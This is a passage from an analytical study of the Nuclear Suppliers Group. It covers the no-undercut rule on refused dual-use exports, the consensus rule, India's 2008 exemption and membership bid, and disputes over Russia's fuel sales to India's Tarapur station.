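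The model's least realistic assumption is that once B undercuts A, A will start selling dangerous machines too. Joint refusal holds because of this threat, but a government that takes proliferation seriously is unlikely to carry it out, since it would be adding to the danger for half the revenue. Yet if A goes on refusing whatever B does, B can undercut it every time and collect 2 on each sale. A would more probably respond in some other way, such as sharing less intelligence with B, ignoring B's own refusals, or holding up something else that B wants. Any such response deters B if B would lose more than 2 from it, even when there is only a single sale.

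The model also leaves out mistaken refusals. If A has misjudged an honest buyer, selling causes no security loss, and joint refusal gives up a sale worth 10. B can point out the mistake during consultation, which is one argument for leaving the final decision with B.

Adding suppliers makes the threat of open competition more severe, because with ten of them each gets only a tenth of the revenue. But a group of ten, and even more so a group of 48, is much more likely to include at least one supplier with a security loss below 5.

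### The same rule in other regimes

Other export control arrangements face the same problem. They differ mainly in whether a government must tell the others before or after it approves the sale, and in how strictly they define a matching sale.

| Arrangement | Duty when another member has refused | What counts as the same sale | Time limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Suppliers Group (dual-use goods) | Consult before approving; tell all members of an approval | "Essentially identical", with no definition in the clause | None in the clause |
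| Australia Group | Consult before approving | The same chemical or biological agent, or equipment of the same or similar specification and performance, for the same consignee | No fixed period; a refusal counts until it expires or the government withdraws it |
| Missile Technology Control Regime | Consult before approving | No public definition | No public limit |
| Wassenaar Arrangement | No duty to consult; tell the other members after approving a sale of more sensitive dual-use goods | An essentially identical transaction that a member refused in the past three years | Preferably 30 days after approval, 60 at most |
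| EU dual-use regulation (487 refusals in 2024) | Consult before approving; explain an approval to the other states and the Commission | Essentially identical technical characteristics, for the same end user or consignee | 10 working days to answer, with an extension of up to 30; governments review refusals within three years |

Wassenaar is the weakest of the five on this point. Under its founding text, one member's refusal explicitly does not oblige the others to refuse. The refusing government may not hear of another member's approval until the goods have left, when it is too late to persuade that member to refuse. The approving government must still tell the other members about the approval, which in the model makes undercutting visible. Members can then respond the next time, but they have lost the chance to correct a mistaken view of the buyer before the sale.

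The Australia Group and the EU both define a matching sale partly by who receives the goods. This makes checking easier, because an officer can compare names, but a buyer can avoid a match by ordering through another company unless officials go by the real end user. The Australia Group's phrase "same or similar specifications and performance" would cover the invented flow-forming machine with its extra roller. Under the NSG's bare wording, an official could defend either counting that machine as a match or not.

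The EU has gone furthest in settling who decides whether a proposed sale is similar to a refused one. The government that issued the refusal has ten working days to say whether it considers the new transaction essentially identical. If it doesn't answer in time, the other government may treat the transaction as different, so exporters aren't held up by a government that never replies. This gives the refusing government a say in a judgment that an NSG member makes alone. It doesn't have a veto, because the consulting government may still approve the sale if it explains its decision to the other EU governments.

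The EU rule is also binding law, and the single market gives member states a strong reason to want it. If France refused to license a machine for export, the seller could usually ship it to another EU country without a licence and apply again there, so one lax licensing office could undo the controls of all the others. The EU's sanctions on Russia contain a similar duty to consult, along with a two-week deadline for reporting refusals.

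The EU publishes figures on refusals, but the NSG does not. According to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026), member states refused 487 dual-use transactions in 2024, worth €0.2 billion. Both figures were lower than in 2023, and they exclude 13 refusals of cyber-surveillance goods. The Commission puts the refused sales at 0.01 per cent of the value of EU goods exports to the rest of the world. A comparison with licensing is more useful. Governments issued 18,549 individual licences that year, about 38 for every refusal, and the refused sales were worth roughly a quarter of one per cent of the authorised trade.

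By these figures, the EU's refusals in one year equal about half the 951 notifications that American auditors found on file across four regimes in 2002. The two counts aren't fully comparable, because the EU total covers goods from all the regimes and also unlisted goods. Still, the comparison suggests that a licensing officer today has far more notices to search than one did in the 1990s.

Old notices add to the number that officials must check. In its account of 2022, the European Commission's *Implementation of Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025) reports that national experts had completed a review of refusals from 2013 and had made progress with those from 2014. Some refusals evidently remain on record for nine years, but a regular review at least makes experts reconsider whether the original suspicion still holds.

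The published EU count cannot show whether the no-undercut rule works, because the Commission's report does not include how often a government consulted another about a refusal or how often it then approved the sale.

### Whether the commitment has held

The public record contains hardly any cases of a supplier checking a sale against another's refusal. In 1999 BXA described the policy and said it was still reporting its refusals, but it named no sale that another member had dropped or approved as a result. The 2026 edition of the group's own account describes the procedure but gives no example of its use.

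This silence results partly from the design. When the commitment works, B consults A and turns the buyer down, and only a few officials know about the order. When it fails because B consults A properly but approves the sale anyway, A learns of the approval in confidence and has reasons not to publicise it, since doing so would reveal its intelligence about the buyer and embarrass a partner. If B consults no one, A doesn't learn of the sale either.

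The best-known disputes inside the group did not test the no-undercut commitment. Russia's sale of nuclear fuel to India and China's sale of reactors to Pakistan both involved Trigger List goods, which the commitment does not cover. Critics complained that the seller had ignored the full-scope safeguards condition, not that it had undercut a member that had refused the same sale.

When Britain tried to stop sales of inverters to Pakistan in 1978, the governments it approached had not promised to consult it. Under the 1992 rules, a single notice would have reached every member, and each would have agreed to consult before selling. This procedure is an improvement, but the number of sales it has stopped is unknown. The claim that members generally honour one another's refusals rests on statements by governments that have an interest in making it.

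### Sellers outside the group

The commitment binds only governments that accepted the memorandum. Anthony and colleagues note that a very wide range of countries can supply dual-use goods, including machine tools and special metals, and that several outside the group have the industrial capacity to undermine it.

In the model, if an outside seller will supply the same machine to anyone, the buyer succeeds whatever A and B do, and each of them suffers the loss of 8. Each therefore gets −8 if both refuse, but about −4.7 if both sell and share the revenue three ways with the outsider. Exporters make this argument for selling whenever a government turns them down, and it is sound when the outside product is as good, but often it isn't. If the outsider's machine is slower or less accurate, or arrives two years later, refusal still delays the buyer, and the security loss from the outsider's sale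 is smaller than 8.

Since 2004 a UN Security Council resolution has required all states to have effective controls on goods that could help to spread nuclear weapons. It obliges a government to check its own exports, but not to respect another government's refusal. A country that follows the guidelines without joining the group, as Pakistan has declared it does, cannot search the denial notices. Even if it wants to respect other governments' refusals, it has no way of knowing when a sale would undercut one.

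Admitting more countries would bring more sellers under the commitment. Anthony and colleagues report that some members oppose this because they want to admit only governments that share their outlook. In the model, a new member whose security loss is 2 learns the other members' suspicions but gains no reason to act on them.

The EU gives the United Kingdom, a former member, limited access to its denial notices because the UK still applies the EU's dual-use regulation to exports from Northern Ireland. For those exports, the European Commission reports, British officials can use a secure electronic tool to look up EU refusals of essentially identical transactions, and must consult the governments that issued them. But Britain is a close partner with a well-developed licensing system, and the arrangement rests on a treaty. Offering the same access to a supplier whose intentions the members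 doubt would be much harder.

### Approvals that nobody reports

A government that approves a matching sale after consultation should notify the other members. No rule requires it to report an approval if it decided that the sale did not match, or if its officer never searched the database. A would most like to know about these approvals, but searching the database for refusals will not show it that B has shipped the machine.

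Such secrecy weakens the restraint that comes from repeated dealings. If A discovers only one in five of B's undercutting sales, B collects 2 from each sale until it is caught, and the threat of open competition deters it only a fifth as much. The condition becomes 0.6w/(1 − w) ≥ 2, so the weight on the future has to be at least about 0.77 instead of 0.4. A government whose weight falls between those two values would keep the commitment if its partners could see its approvals, and break it if they usually couldn't.

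Suppliers do report approvals elsewhere in the nuclear field, as in the Zangger Committee's yearly returns. When NSG members opened civil nuclear trade with India in 2008, they agreed to report the Trigger List transfers to India that they approved. The group says they have done so at every regular meeting of the Consultative Group and the Plenary since. Members can evidently share approvals when enough of them worry about the recipient.

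Reporting every dual-use approval would be a much larger task. EU governments alone issue more than 18,000 individual licences a year, and reporting each one would reveal a customer to the governments of competing firms. Members could instead be required to report an approval only when the buyer is already the subject of an active denial notice. This narrower duty would cover most of the problem. A could then see that B had approved the sale of a four-roller machine to the company A had refused, and could dispute B's view that the two machines were different. A would learn this after B had issued the licence, as Wassenaar members do, but B would know in advance that A would find out.

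## Making decisions when all 48 governments must agree

NSG members are already supposed to tell one another when they approve a sale essentially identical to one that another member refused. Extending that duty to every dual-use sale to a buyer that another member has refused would require a rule change that all 48 governments accept. The IAEA text of May 2026 states the consensus rule in one sentence and does not define consensus or describe any vote. In practice, a government that dislikes a proposal can let it through by staying silent, but a government that objects stops it, even if it exports almost no nuclear goods.

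### What a single government can block

Members need consensus to change the guidelines or either list, to admit a new member, to choose a chair, and to exempt a country from a condition of supply. Each government grants or refuses export licences on its own.

Consensus seems to work smoothly for technical changes to the lists. The Consultative Group can ask a Technical Experts Group whether, for example, the limits for a listed machine are out of date, and the experts send back a recommendation for the members to adopt. Between 2010 and 2013 the members reviewed both lists and agreed on 54 amendments. Engineers from rival governments can usually agree on a machine's operating temperature, and presumably few of these changes prevented an important sale.

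Political questions are harder, and the effect of a veto depends on what the guidelines already allow. If they plainly forbid selling a reactor to a certain country, a member that wants to make the sale without breaking them needs an exemption, and any one of the other 47 members can block it.

If the selling government maintains that the guidelines already allow the sale, perhaps because of an old contract, it can license the sale at home without the group's approval. The group can declare the sale improper only by consensus, so the seller can block that declaration even if all 47 other members support it.

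Consensus protects whatever text is in force. In 1975 no rule required full-scope safeguards, and France could block one. After 1992 the rule existed, so governments that wanted to sell to India had to persuade all the others.

Even if a member blocks an exemption, the seller's government could license the reactor and accept the dispute that followed. The veto is therefore only as strong as that government's reluctance to be seen breaking the rule.

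### Why size matters

Suppose each member accepts a proposal with probability p, independently of the others. The probability that all n members accept it is pⁿ. With p = 0.95, the seven governments that began meeting in 1975 would agree about 70 per cent of the time:

0.95⁷ ≈ 0.70

The fifteen governments of 1977 would agree about 46 per cent of the time, and today's 48 about 9 per cent:

0.95⁴⁸ ≈ 0.09

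For 48 members to have the same 70 per cent chance of agreeing that seven had, each would need about a 99.3 per cent chance of accepting a proposal, so support would have to be nearly unanimous before discussion starts.

Agreement is in some ways easier than the calculation suggests, because governments do not decide independently. Every EU country belongs to the NSG, and EU governments often settle on a common position first. If all 27 always took the same position, the group would contain 22 separate decision-makers, and the chance of agreement would rise from 9 to about 32 per cent. Diplomats also redraft a proposal until the likely objectors can accept it, so the text that reaches a Plenary is more likely to be approved than the first draft. And a government willing to object alongside ten others may not want to be the last one objecting.

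Other links between governments make agreement harder. A member may object because a rival made the proposal, or hold up a proposal it doesn't mind in order to win a concession elsewhere. The average of 0.95 can also conceal one determined opponent. If 47 members each accept with probability 0.97 and the last never accepts, the average is still about 0.95, but the proposal cannot pass. So predicting what will happen to a contested proposal requires knowing whether any single government cares enough to keep refusing, and for how long.

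### Seven years on enrichment and reprocessing

Objections can change a proposed rule without blocking it, as happened when members tried to tighten paragraph 6, on enrichment and reprocessing exports. The original paragraph asked suppliers only to "exercise restraint". In February 2004, after the exposure of A. Q. Khan's network, President George W. Bush proposed that suppliers refuse this technology to any state that did not already have full-scale, working plants. Most members rejected the proposal. According to *Nuclear Politics of Denial* (Pretorius, 2013), American insistence on a ban stalled the talks for four years, until the United States accepted a list of criteria in 2008.

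The members then argued about the criteria. Brazil, Argentina and South Africa objected to a draft that required the buyer to have an additional protocol in force. Brazil and Argentina had no such protocol and showed no intention of concluding one. South Africa had concluded one in 2002, so its objection looked odd to American arms control analysts. Pretorius attributes the objection to South Africa's membership of the Non-Aligned Movement, a large bloc of mostly developing states. In her account, South Africa did not want to help the nuclear powers restrict what the NPT calls an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear technology while they kept their own weapons. She adds that it had commercial interests to protect.

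Members got past the impasse by letting a regional inspection arrangement substitute for the protocol. This exception covered Brazil and Argentina, which inspect each other's nuclear material through a joint agency. One draft limited it to arrangements made before a certain year, so only the Brazilian-Argentine agency and its European counterpart could have qualified. South Africa also objected to the exception, and the text that members adopted in 2011 has no cutoff date.

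In 2009, while the talks dragged on, the G8 governments agreed at their L'Aquila summit to apply the draft to their own exports for a year. The G8 included the United States, Russia and France, so most of the governments able to sell an enrichment plant were following the draft before the Nuclear Suppliers Group adopted a version of it. Governments can do this whenever the main sellers of a product are few and agree with one another.

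### The exemption for India

In July 2005 President Bush and the Indian prime minister, Manmohan Singh, announced that they would open civil nuclear trade between their countries. India had nuclear weapons and no full-scope safeguards, so the NSG guidelines ruled out almost every sale the two leaders had in mind. Under the Hyde Act, which Congress passed in December 2006, the president could waive American export law for India only if, among other things, the NSG had decided by consensus to permit the trade. This gave governments with little nuclear industry a say over American reactor exports to India.

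Supporters argued that the deal would bring more of India's nuclear industry under inspection, since India had promised to put 14 of its 22 power reactors under safeguards. Opponents replied that a country outside the NPT would get the trade that others had earned by giving up nuclear weapons. They also feared that imported fuel for civil reactors would free India's scarce domestic uranium for bombs.

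The IAEA's board approved a safeguards agreement for India's civil facilities on 1 August 2008. On 21 and 22 August the NSG, which then had 45 members, met in Vienna to discuss an American draft with few conditions, but reached no agreement. Austria, Ireland, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway and Switzerland led the objectors. They wanted an end to trade if India tested another weapon, a bar on enrichment and reprocessing exports, and regular reviews of India's conduct.

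The members met again on 4 September. The Bush administration was short of time, because Congress still had to approve the deal before it adjourned and the president would leave office in January. He and his secretary of state, Condoleezza Rice, telephoned leaders and ministers in the reluctant countries. France and Russia, which hoped to sell reactors to India, also supported the exemption. On 5 September the Indian foreign minister, Pranab Mukherjee, publicly repeated that India would keep its moratorium on testing and would not join an arms race. China, which had mostly let other countries argue against the exemption, raised doubts late in the talks but did not block it. The members approved the exemption on 6 September.

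Outsiders cannot easily judge how much the telephone calls and Mukherjee's statement each achieved, because delegates met in private and most accounts come from people who talked to journalists, often with an agenda. The statement at least gave the objectors a new Indian assurance to show their parliaments.

The text, which appears in the Nuclear Suppliers Group's *INFCIRC/734*, begins with steps that India had taken "voluntarily". India had separated its civil nuclear facilities from its military ones, concluded the safeguards agreement, and promised an additional protocol for the civil side. It had also agreed not to transfer enrichment and reprocessing technology to states that lacked it, to run an effective export control system, to follow the NSG guidelines, to continue its moratorium, and to support a treaty to end production of bomb material.

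On that basis, members may sell Trigger List goods to India "notwithstanding" the full-scope safeguards condition, if India uses them for peaceful purposes in civil facilities under IAEA safeguards. A parallel clause covers dual-use goods. India's weapons plants remain closed to inspectors and ineligible for imports.

The objectors got a weaker version of each of their main demands.

| What the objectors wanted | What the final text contains |
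|---|---|
| An end to trade if India tests a weapon | The moratorium appears among India's commitments; any member can call a meeting if it thinks circumstances require one |
| No enrichment or reprocessing exports | These exports stay subject to the guidelines' special controls |
| Regular reviews of India's conduct | Members report approved Trigger List transfers at each Plenary and consult regularly |

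The members adopted the policy "without prejudice to national positions", which let governments accept the same text while reading it differently. New Zealand said afterwards that it expected the exemption to become void if India conducted a nuclear test, but nothing in the text would void it. Members would meet under the guidelines' consultation paragraph, which allows them to agree to end supplies, and a government with reactor contracts in India could decline to agree. The group would struggle to withdraw the exemption because doing so requires the same consensus that made it hard to obtain. Each of the other governments could still stop its own exports.

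The objectors eventually won stricter limits on enrichment and reprocessing exports than they had in 2008. When the exemption passed that year, the special controls on these exports required little more than restraint. The 2011 revision made NPT membership a condition of such exports, and this applied to India because the exemption had left these sales subject to the same paragraphs. India had no seat in the group, so it could not block the revision, and Indian politicians complained that the group had taken back part of what it had granted.

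The exemption allowed governments to sell nuclear goods to India but did not require them to. France signed a nuclear cooperation agreement with India on 30 September 2008, before the United States had completed its own. Australia had joined the consensus but refused for several more years to sell India uranium because India was outside the NPT.

### India's application to join

The 2008 text asked the NSG's chair to consult India about changes to the guidelines, which let India give its views but gave it no vote or veto. President Obama endorsed Indian membership in 2010, and India formally applied in May 2016. Pakistan applied about a week later.

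The members discussed the matter at their Plenary in Seoul that June but reached no agreement. China's chief arms control negotiator, Wang Qun, said that a new member must belong to the NPT and that China had not invented this requirement. Later that year China proposed that the members first agree on a formula that applied equally to every country outside the treaty, and only then consider individual applications. According to press reports, several other governments, including some that had objected in 2008, also wanted to settle the criteria first.

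A strict NPT requirement would permanently exclude India from the group unless India disarmed or NPT members amended the treaty. India first tested a nuclear device in 1974, after the treaty's 1967 cut-off, so it could join the treaty only as a state without nuclear weapons.

India and its supporters had two main replies. One relies on the admission criteria, which are factors to consider, not strict conditions. An American paper circulated in 2011 had already argued that members could therefore admit India without changing the rules. The rules also accept several regional treaties in place of the NPT, but India belongs to none of them.

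The other reply was that France had set a precedent by taking part in the group from 1975, although it joined the NPT only in 1992. Chinese officials answered that France was a founder, so the group had never had to decide whether to admit it. That is accurate, but it doesn't explain why treaty membership should matter more for a newcomer than for a founder. A better argument for China's position is that most states gave up nuclear weapons when they joined the NPT, and some would see India's admission as a reward for refusing to do so.

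China is also a rival of India and a close partner of Pakistan, and Indian commentators usually attribute its position to those relationships. Both the principle and the rivalry would lead China to this position, so its conduct in this case can't show which one matters more. China's response to an agreed formula that India met and Pakistan did not would be a clearer test.

Late in 2016 Rafael Grossi, the Argentine diplomat who had just finished a term as chair, circulated a draft formula for admitting states outside the NPT. It set out nine commitments for applicants, most of which resembled what India had promised in 2008. It also suggested that such a state, once admitted, should not block the admission of another. Without that clause, India could enter first and keep Pakistan out indefinitely. Critics objected that the commitments required little that India had not already accepted, and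 Pakistan thought the formula was designed for India. The members did not adopt it.

The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation writes that the group has denied both bids each time because neither country is in the NPT. "Denied" suggests a firmer decision than consensus requires, since members need not vote a candidate down. An application can stay pending for as long as one government withholds its agreement, and India's has been pending since 2016. The IAEA text records that the Seoul Plenary endorsed a paper on processing government assurances, but it does not mention the applications.

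India says it wants to join for access to raw nuclear materials for its power programme, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. This is its most practical reason for applying, but the 2008 exemption already lets members sell it uranium. India still lacks access to the denial notifications and a veto of its own, including over rules such as the 2011 revision. Admitting India would give it that veto, and the official account describes no procedure for taking it back.

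### The group since the invasion of Ukraine

Russia and Ukraine both belong to the NSG, and either can block any decision. Russia launched a full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 and seized the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power station that March. The NSG's guidelines cover exports and have no provision for a member that attacks another member's power station.

The next Plenary took place four months later in Warsaw, chaired by Poland, one of Ukraine's firmest supporters. *Minister Zbigniew Rau took part in the Warsaw Plenary* (2022), a summary by Poland's Ministry of Foreign Affairs that does not mention Russia, records that the members approved Argentina as the next chair. They also began reviewing the group's good-practice papers, which advise governments and companies on how to run controls.

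Technical work continued. The members clarified and updated both lists at Buenos Aires in July 2023, according to the Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Chair's Corner*. At Rio de Janeiro in July 2024 they endorsed a five-year review of enrichment technology and commercial practice, which concluded that the corresponding paragraph of the guidelines needed no change. In 2025 they revised the entry for turboexpanders and finished reviewing the papers on technology transfers and on compliance inside companies. The IAEA published three years of list changes together on 21 April 2026, and the members agreed on a new edition of the group's official account that spring.

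South Africa hosted the Plenary marking the group's fiftieth anniversary in Cape Town from 21 to 25 July 2025. It was still the latest Plenary when *Statement by Ambassador Francisco Tropepi* (Tropepi, 2026) summed up the group's work for the NPT review conference in May 2026. By then Argentina had taken the chair again, for a term due to end with the following Plenary. The four-paragraph *Chair's Statement, Plenary Meeting of the Nuclear Suppliers Group* (South Africa's Department of International Relations and Cooperation, 2025) reports that members reaffirmed their commitment to the guidelines and "exchanged perspectives on the current global geopolitical environment", but it does not name Russia or Ukraine. In *Chair's Corner*, the outgoing South African chair, Mabhongo, had described the group as "a technical body", and technical matters were the ones on which members could agree that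 year.

The group's record before the 2022 invasion looks similarly modest, so the war alone does not seem to explain it. According to the IAEA text, the 2016 Plenary produced a paper on government assurances, the 2017 Plenary guidance on outreach, and the 2019 Plenary an explanatory video. India's application had been stuck for nearly six years when the invasion began. The most recent response to a major proliferation crisis listed in the text is the catch-all provision of 2004.

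There are still some signs of strain. The 2021 meeting in Brussels, the last before Russia's invasion of Ukraine, issued a statement in the group's name (Nuclear Suppliers Group, *Public Statement of the 2021 NSG Plenary*, 2021), but the 2025 statement came from the chair. A chair may be able to issue a text that not every government would sign, though neither statement explains the change.

The IAEA text was revised in 2026, but its example of members agreeing on a position on North Korea dates from 2019. In 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the UN panel that monitored sanctions on North Korea, so a new joint position would probably be harder to reach.

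The consensus rule may also have affected the choice of chairs. Since Poland's term ended, Argentina, Brazil, South Africa and Argentina again have led the group, and none of these governments joined the Western sanctions on Russia. Russia might not have consented to a chair from a government at odds with it. The pattern could also be coincidence, since the chair depends on who volunteers.

Like the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the Zangger Committee works by consensus and includes Russia, Ukraine, China and the United States. The NPT Briefing Book reports that in November 2025 its members amended their control list to clarify that heavy water is controlled only when it is meant for reactors. So governments at war can still agree on the wording of a control list, at least when the change is technical and takes nothing from either side.

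### Why the members keep the rule

The strongest practical reason for consensus is that the guidelines work only through national law. If 40 governments outvoted eight on a new condition, the eight would still issue licences under their own statutes, and the majority could not make them apply the condition. Exporters in the 40 countries would then lose orders to competitors in the other eight. This would defeat what Pretorius describes as a less acknowledged purpose of the group, which is to share the commercial cost of restraint so that no supplier bears it alone.

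Governments also regard export decisions as part of their sovereignty. The IAEA text calls them the "prerogative and right of all States" and notes that the NPT places the duty to control exports on "each State Party". Under majority voting, a government could be expected to refuse a sale that its law permits and its ministers support.

The consensus rule keeps important suppliers in the group. Without it, France would have had good reason to leave the London talks in 1975. Today the same applies to Russia, which builds more reactors abroad than any other country, and to China. If either left after losing a vote, the other members would lose its promise to consult on refused dual-use sales and the chance to question it in meetings. But a supplier that stays and blocks every rule it dislikes also limits what the others can achieve, and they can't test whether it would leave if outvoted without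 risking its departure.

These arguments for consensus are strongest for new restrictions, which every member must apply at home. An exemption requires nothing of a government that dislikes it, as Australia's refusal to sell uranium showed. But there is still a case for requiring unanimity on exemptions, because they free competitors from a restraint that the others accepted on the understanding that everyone would share it. A chair has no power over anyone's exports, so neither national law nor shared commercial restraint gives much reason to let one government block the other 47 from choosing one.

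## Responding to a supplier accused of breaking the guidelines

A member accused of breaking the guidelines keeps its seat and its veto while the others decide what to do. The group has no court. GAO found in 2002 that the group and the three similar regimes had no means of their own to monitor members or enforce commitments, and relied on diplomatic pressure and whatever intelligence members chose to share.

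The other members also have to find out about the sale. In May 2002 the United States proposed that NSG members report the licences they approve, which would have made improper sales easier to spot. In September the members discussed the idea, but some worried about giving away commercial secrets. One State Department official told GAO that such reports were unnecessary because members were "self-policing".

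### What the consultation paragraph covers

Paragraph 16 of Part 1 contains the guidelines' only procedure for handling an alleged violation. Under the text the IAEA published in 2011, suppliers should consult promptly if any of them believes there has been "a violation of supplier/recipient understanding resulting from these Guidelines". They first establish whether the violation happened and how serious it was. Meanwhile, no supplier should do anything that could prejudice measures the others may take towards the recipient, and each should consider suspending its own Trigger List sales. The suppliers should then agree on a response, which could include ending nuclear transfers "to that recipient".

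A supplier/recipient understanding is a promise between seller and buyer, such as the buyer's assurance that it will not use a reactor to make a bomb. The guidelines' examples of a breach are a nuclear explosion and a recipient's violation or illegal termination of safeguards. If a government sells a reactor to a country without full-scope safeguards, buyer and seller may keep every promise they made to each other, but the seller has broken its promise to the other suppliers. The procedure does not mention that promise.

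A determined government could argue for a broader reading, because the opening words don't say who must have committed the violation and the list of responses is open-ended. A seller that left a required assurance out of its contract might then fall under the paragraph. But the narrow reading fits the text much better, because the rest of the paragraph concerns dealings with the recipient. Under the broader reading, the buyer would bear the penalty for the seller's breach.

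The members have expanded the paragraph without closing this gap. The IAEA's *Communication Received from Certain Member States Regarding Guidelines* (1992), an earlier version, already contains the passage on supplier/recipient understandings. By 2011 the members had added that suppliers should consider suspending sales to a country that the IAEA reports for a serious safeguards breach. They had also agreed to hold an extraordinary Plenary within a month if the IAEA's board finds a recipient in non-compliance. Both additions concern buyers, and no deadline or special meeting applies when the accused government is a seller.

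Under paragraph 16, suppliers should also consult through regular channels on "matters connected with the implementation" of the guidelines. Any member may therefore raise another's sale, but the talks need not lead to a finding on whether it broke the guidelines. Paragraph 11 calls for "penalties for violations", but these are penalties in national law, which can punish a company that exports without a licence but not a government that grants one improperly.

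The guidelines therefore provide no agreed way to find a supplier in breach. Even on the broader reading, the accused could veto a finding, because nothing in the text requires it to stand aside. It could also veto a shared interpretation of the disputed rule, even if no supplier were accused in it.

### What one government can do alone

Members can still act separately, and none of the following steps needs the group's approval.

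| Step | Who can take it alone | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Ask questions at a meeting | Any member | Very little, though an evasive answer may go unchallenged |
| Record an objection | Any member | Little at first; if the sale goes ahead, the objector has to do more or accept it |
| Protest to the seller, or lobby other capitals | Any member | Officials' time, and goodwill that the government may need for other business |
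| Accuse the seller publicly | Any member | Worse relations, possible exposure of intelligence, and scrutiny of the accuser's own exports |
| Impose national sanctions | A government with the legal powers and enough trade to hurt the seller | Lost business for its own companies, and possible retaliation |
| Withhold its own cooperation | A government that provides something the seller wants | Whatever it was gaining from the cooperation |

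The easiest step for other members is to question the supplier, but the supplier decides how fully to answer. Hibbs (2011) reports in *Moving Forward on China, Pakistan, and the NSG* that when several members asked China at the 2010 Plenary about its plans to sell more reactors to Pakistan, Chinese officials gave only vague assurances that their exports would follow the guidelines.

Diplomatic protests are common, at least from the United States. GAO counted at least 34 that the State Department sent to 11 other members of the four regimes between 1998 and 2002, each questioning whether a proposed export was consistent with the member's commitments. It did not report how many of those exports the sellers abandoned. Its count also leaves out other governments' protests, because it was auditing the American government.

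Sanctions are rarer, partly because the government that imposes them bears the cost while all the others benefit. Suppose a sale would do each of 47 members harm worth 2, and any one of them could stop it with sanctions that cost it 5. Stopping the sale would be worth 94 to the members together, but a member acting alone would lose 3. If all 47 shared the cost, each would pay about 0.11, but the guidelines do not provide for sharing it. A member that stood to lose 8 from the sale would gain 3 by acting alone, so it might impose the sanctions. This may be why sanctions have mostly come from the United States, which in January 1999 penalised a Russian reactor institute that it accused of helping Iran.

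A government also has to consider how pressure on a supplier might affect the group. The Carnegie Endowment's *Future of Nuclear Suppliers Group* (2011) summarises Hibbs's view that members should respond to China's apparent non-compliance in the way that least damages the export control regime. A response strong enough to stop a sale could also drive the seller out of the group. Russia hinted at leaving in 2000, in a dispute over fuel for an Indian power station.

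### The safety exception and Russia's fuel for Tarapur

India's Tarapur power station has two American-built reactors. The United States supplied their fuel until 1980, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Ships Nuclear Fuel to India*. France took over, but stopped in 1991 when it began to require full-scope safeguards. China, which was not yet an NSG member, agreed to supply fuel in 1995 and stopped after India's nuclear tests in 1998. India then turned to Russia.

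Russian law seemed to rule out the sale, because a decree that President Yeltsin signed in March 1992 imposed the full-scope condition without exceptions. Anthony and colleagues report that Russia amended the decree on 7 May 2000, soon after Vladimir Putin's inauguration, to add an exception for safety. The NSG guidelines already contained one, so the amendment brought Russian law into line with them. On 16 August a fuel plant near Moscow agreed to supply India with about 58 tonnes of uranium dioxide pellets, enriched to between 1.66 and 2.6 per cent.

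The safety exception in paragraph 4(b) covers "exceptional cases" in which the goods are "deemed essential" to running an existing, safeguarded plant safely. Tarapur's reactors were already operating under IAEA safeguards, so the dispute was about whether the goods were "essential". The clause does not specify who decides this, so in practice the supplier makes the first judgment, and nobody can overrule it.

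Russia argued that the reactors needed the fuel to operate safely. A State Department official told the Arms Control Association that the deal "does not come close" to meeting the safety requirements. The physics favours the American view, because a reactor that runs short of fuel loses power and eventually stops. Its operators must still cool the fuel inside, but that doesn't require new fuel. Russia's case would have been stronger if the operators were tempted to stretch their supply by leaving old fuel rods in the core too long, when they are more likely to leak.

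Russia's reading would also leave very little of the full-scope condition for fuel sales. Every reactor needs fuel to operate, and every government wants its reactors to operate safely. If that were enough to justify a sale, a supplier could refuel any safeguarded reactor in India or Pakistan indefinitely, and such sales would no longer be exceptional.

At a special meeting in December 2000, 32 of the 34 governments present declared that the shipment would be inconsistent with Russia's commitments, according to GAO. The group then had 39 members, so five were presumably absent. The two present that did not join the declaration were probably Russia and Belarus, since Anthony and colleagues name Belarus as the only other member that did not criticise the supply. The declaration expressed the opinions of 32 governments and did not count as a finding by the group.

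Russia's atomic energy minister, Evgeny Adamov, responded by hinting that Moscow could leave the NSG if the group kept causing problems for its nuclear trade. Russia shipped the fuel in early 2001, in January according to GAO and in mid-February according to Anthony and colleagues. Several countries and the European Union sent notes of protest. On 16 February the State Department's deputy spokesman accused Russia of violating its commitments and called on it to cancel the arrangement (Reeker 2001, *U.S. Deeply Regrets Russian Shipment of Uranium Fuel to India*). He said Russia's transfers of sensitive technology would be an important item in the new Bush administration's talks with Moscow.

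Neither GAO nor Anthony and colleagues report any sanctions over the sale, and Russia stayed in the group. At their Plenary in Aspen that May, the members agreed to consider ways to engage non-member countries that had developed nuclear programmes, as India had.

Citing the State Department, GAO called the shipment the clearest and most serious violation of a regime commitment. Officials had told GAO that commitments are hard to enforce because they are informal, their wording is often vague, members disagree about which buyers are dangerous, and it can be impossible to tell whether a government knew about an illicit transfer. The last reason did not apply to Tarapur, because Russia had announced the deal six months before the fuel left and everyone knew which reactors would use it. Almost every member present agreed that the sale was improper, but they could not stop it.

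### The second supply, in 2006

By early 2006 Tarapur was short of fuel again. Russia notified the NSG that it intended to supply a limited amount under the safety exception, according to an Indian government statement that the Indian Embassy (2006) published on 14 March. The government said the fuel would keep the plant running safely and provide "much needed electricity" to the western power grid. The exception does not cover supplying fuel to meet a need for electricity.

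The United States again wanted Russia to wait. In 2001 it had called a similar sale a violation. This time it called the deal premature because India had not yet carried out its promise to separate its civil nuclear facilities from its military ones, reports the Indian magazine Frontline. Between the two deals came the July 2005 joint statement on opening nuclear trade with India. American law still prevented the United States from fuelling Tarapur itself, but in that statement it had undertaken to encourage its partners to consider India's request "expeditiously", as a second Indian Embassy release pointed out.

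Mikhail Fradkov, the Russian prime minister, said that the offer did not contradict Russia's international commitments. Dawn's *Russia rejects US plea to delay supply* reports that Russia rejected the American request for a delay and delivered the fuel. Edward Markey, a Democratic congressman who opposed the American deal with India, told the newspaper that the United States could not "plausibly" tell others not to ship nuclear material to India while preparing to do so itself.

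Thirty delegations spoke about the American plan at a meeting in Vienna on 22 and 23 March 2006, and most were sceptical, according to the Arms Control Association. The United States had led the criticism of a sale to India in 2001, and now it was seeking permission for much larger ones. The group never published a ruling on either shipment. After the 2008 exemption, members could sell fuel to Tarapur without relying on the safety clause.

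### Whether pressure restrains suppliers

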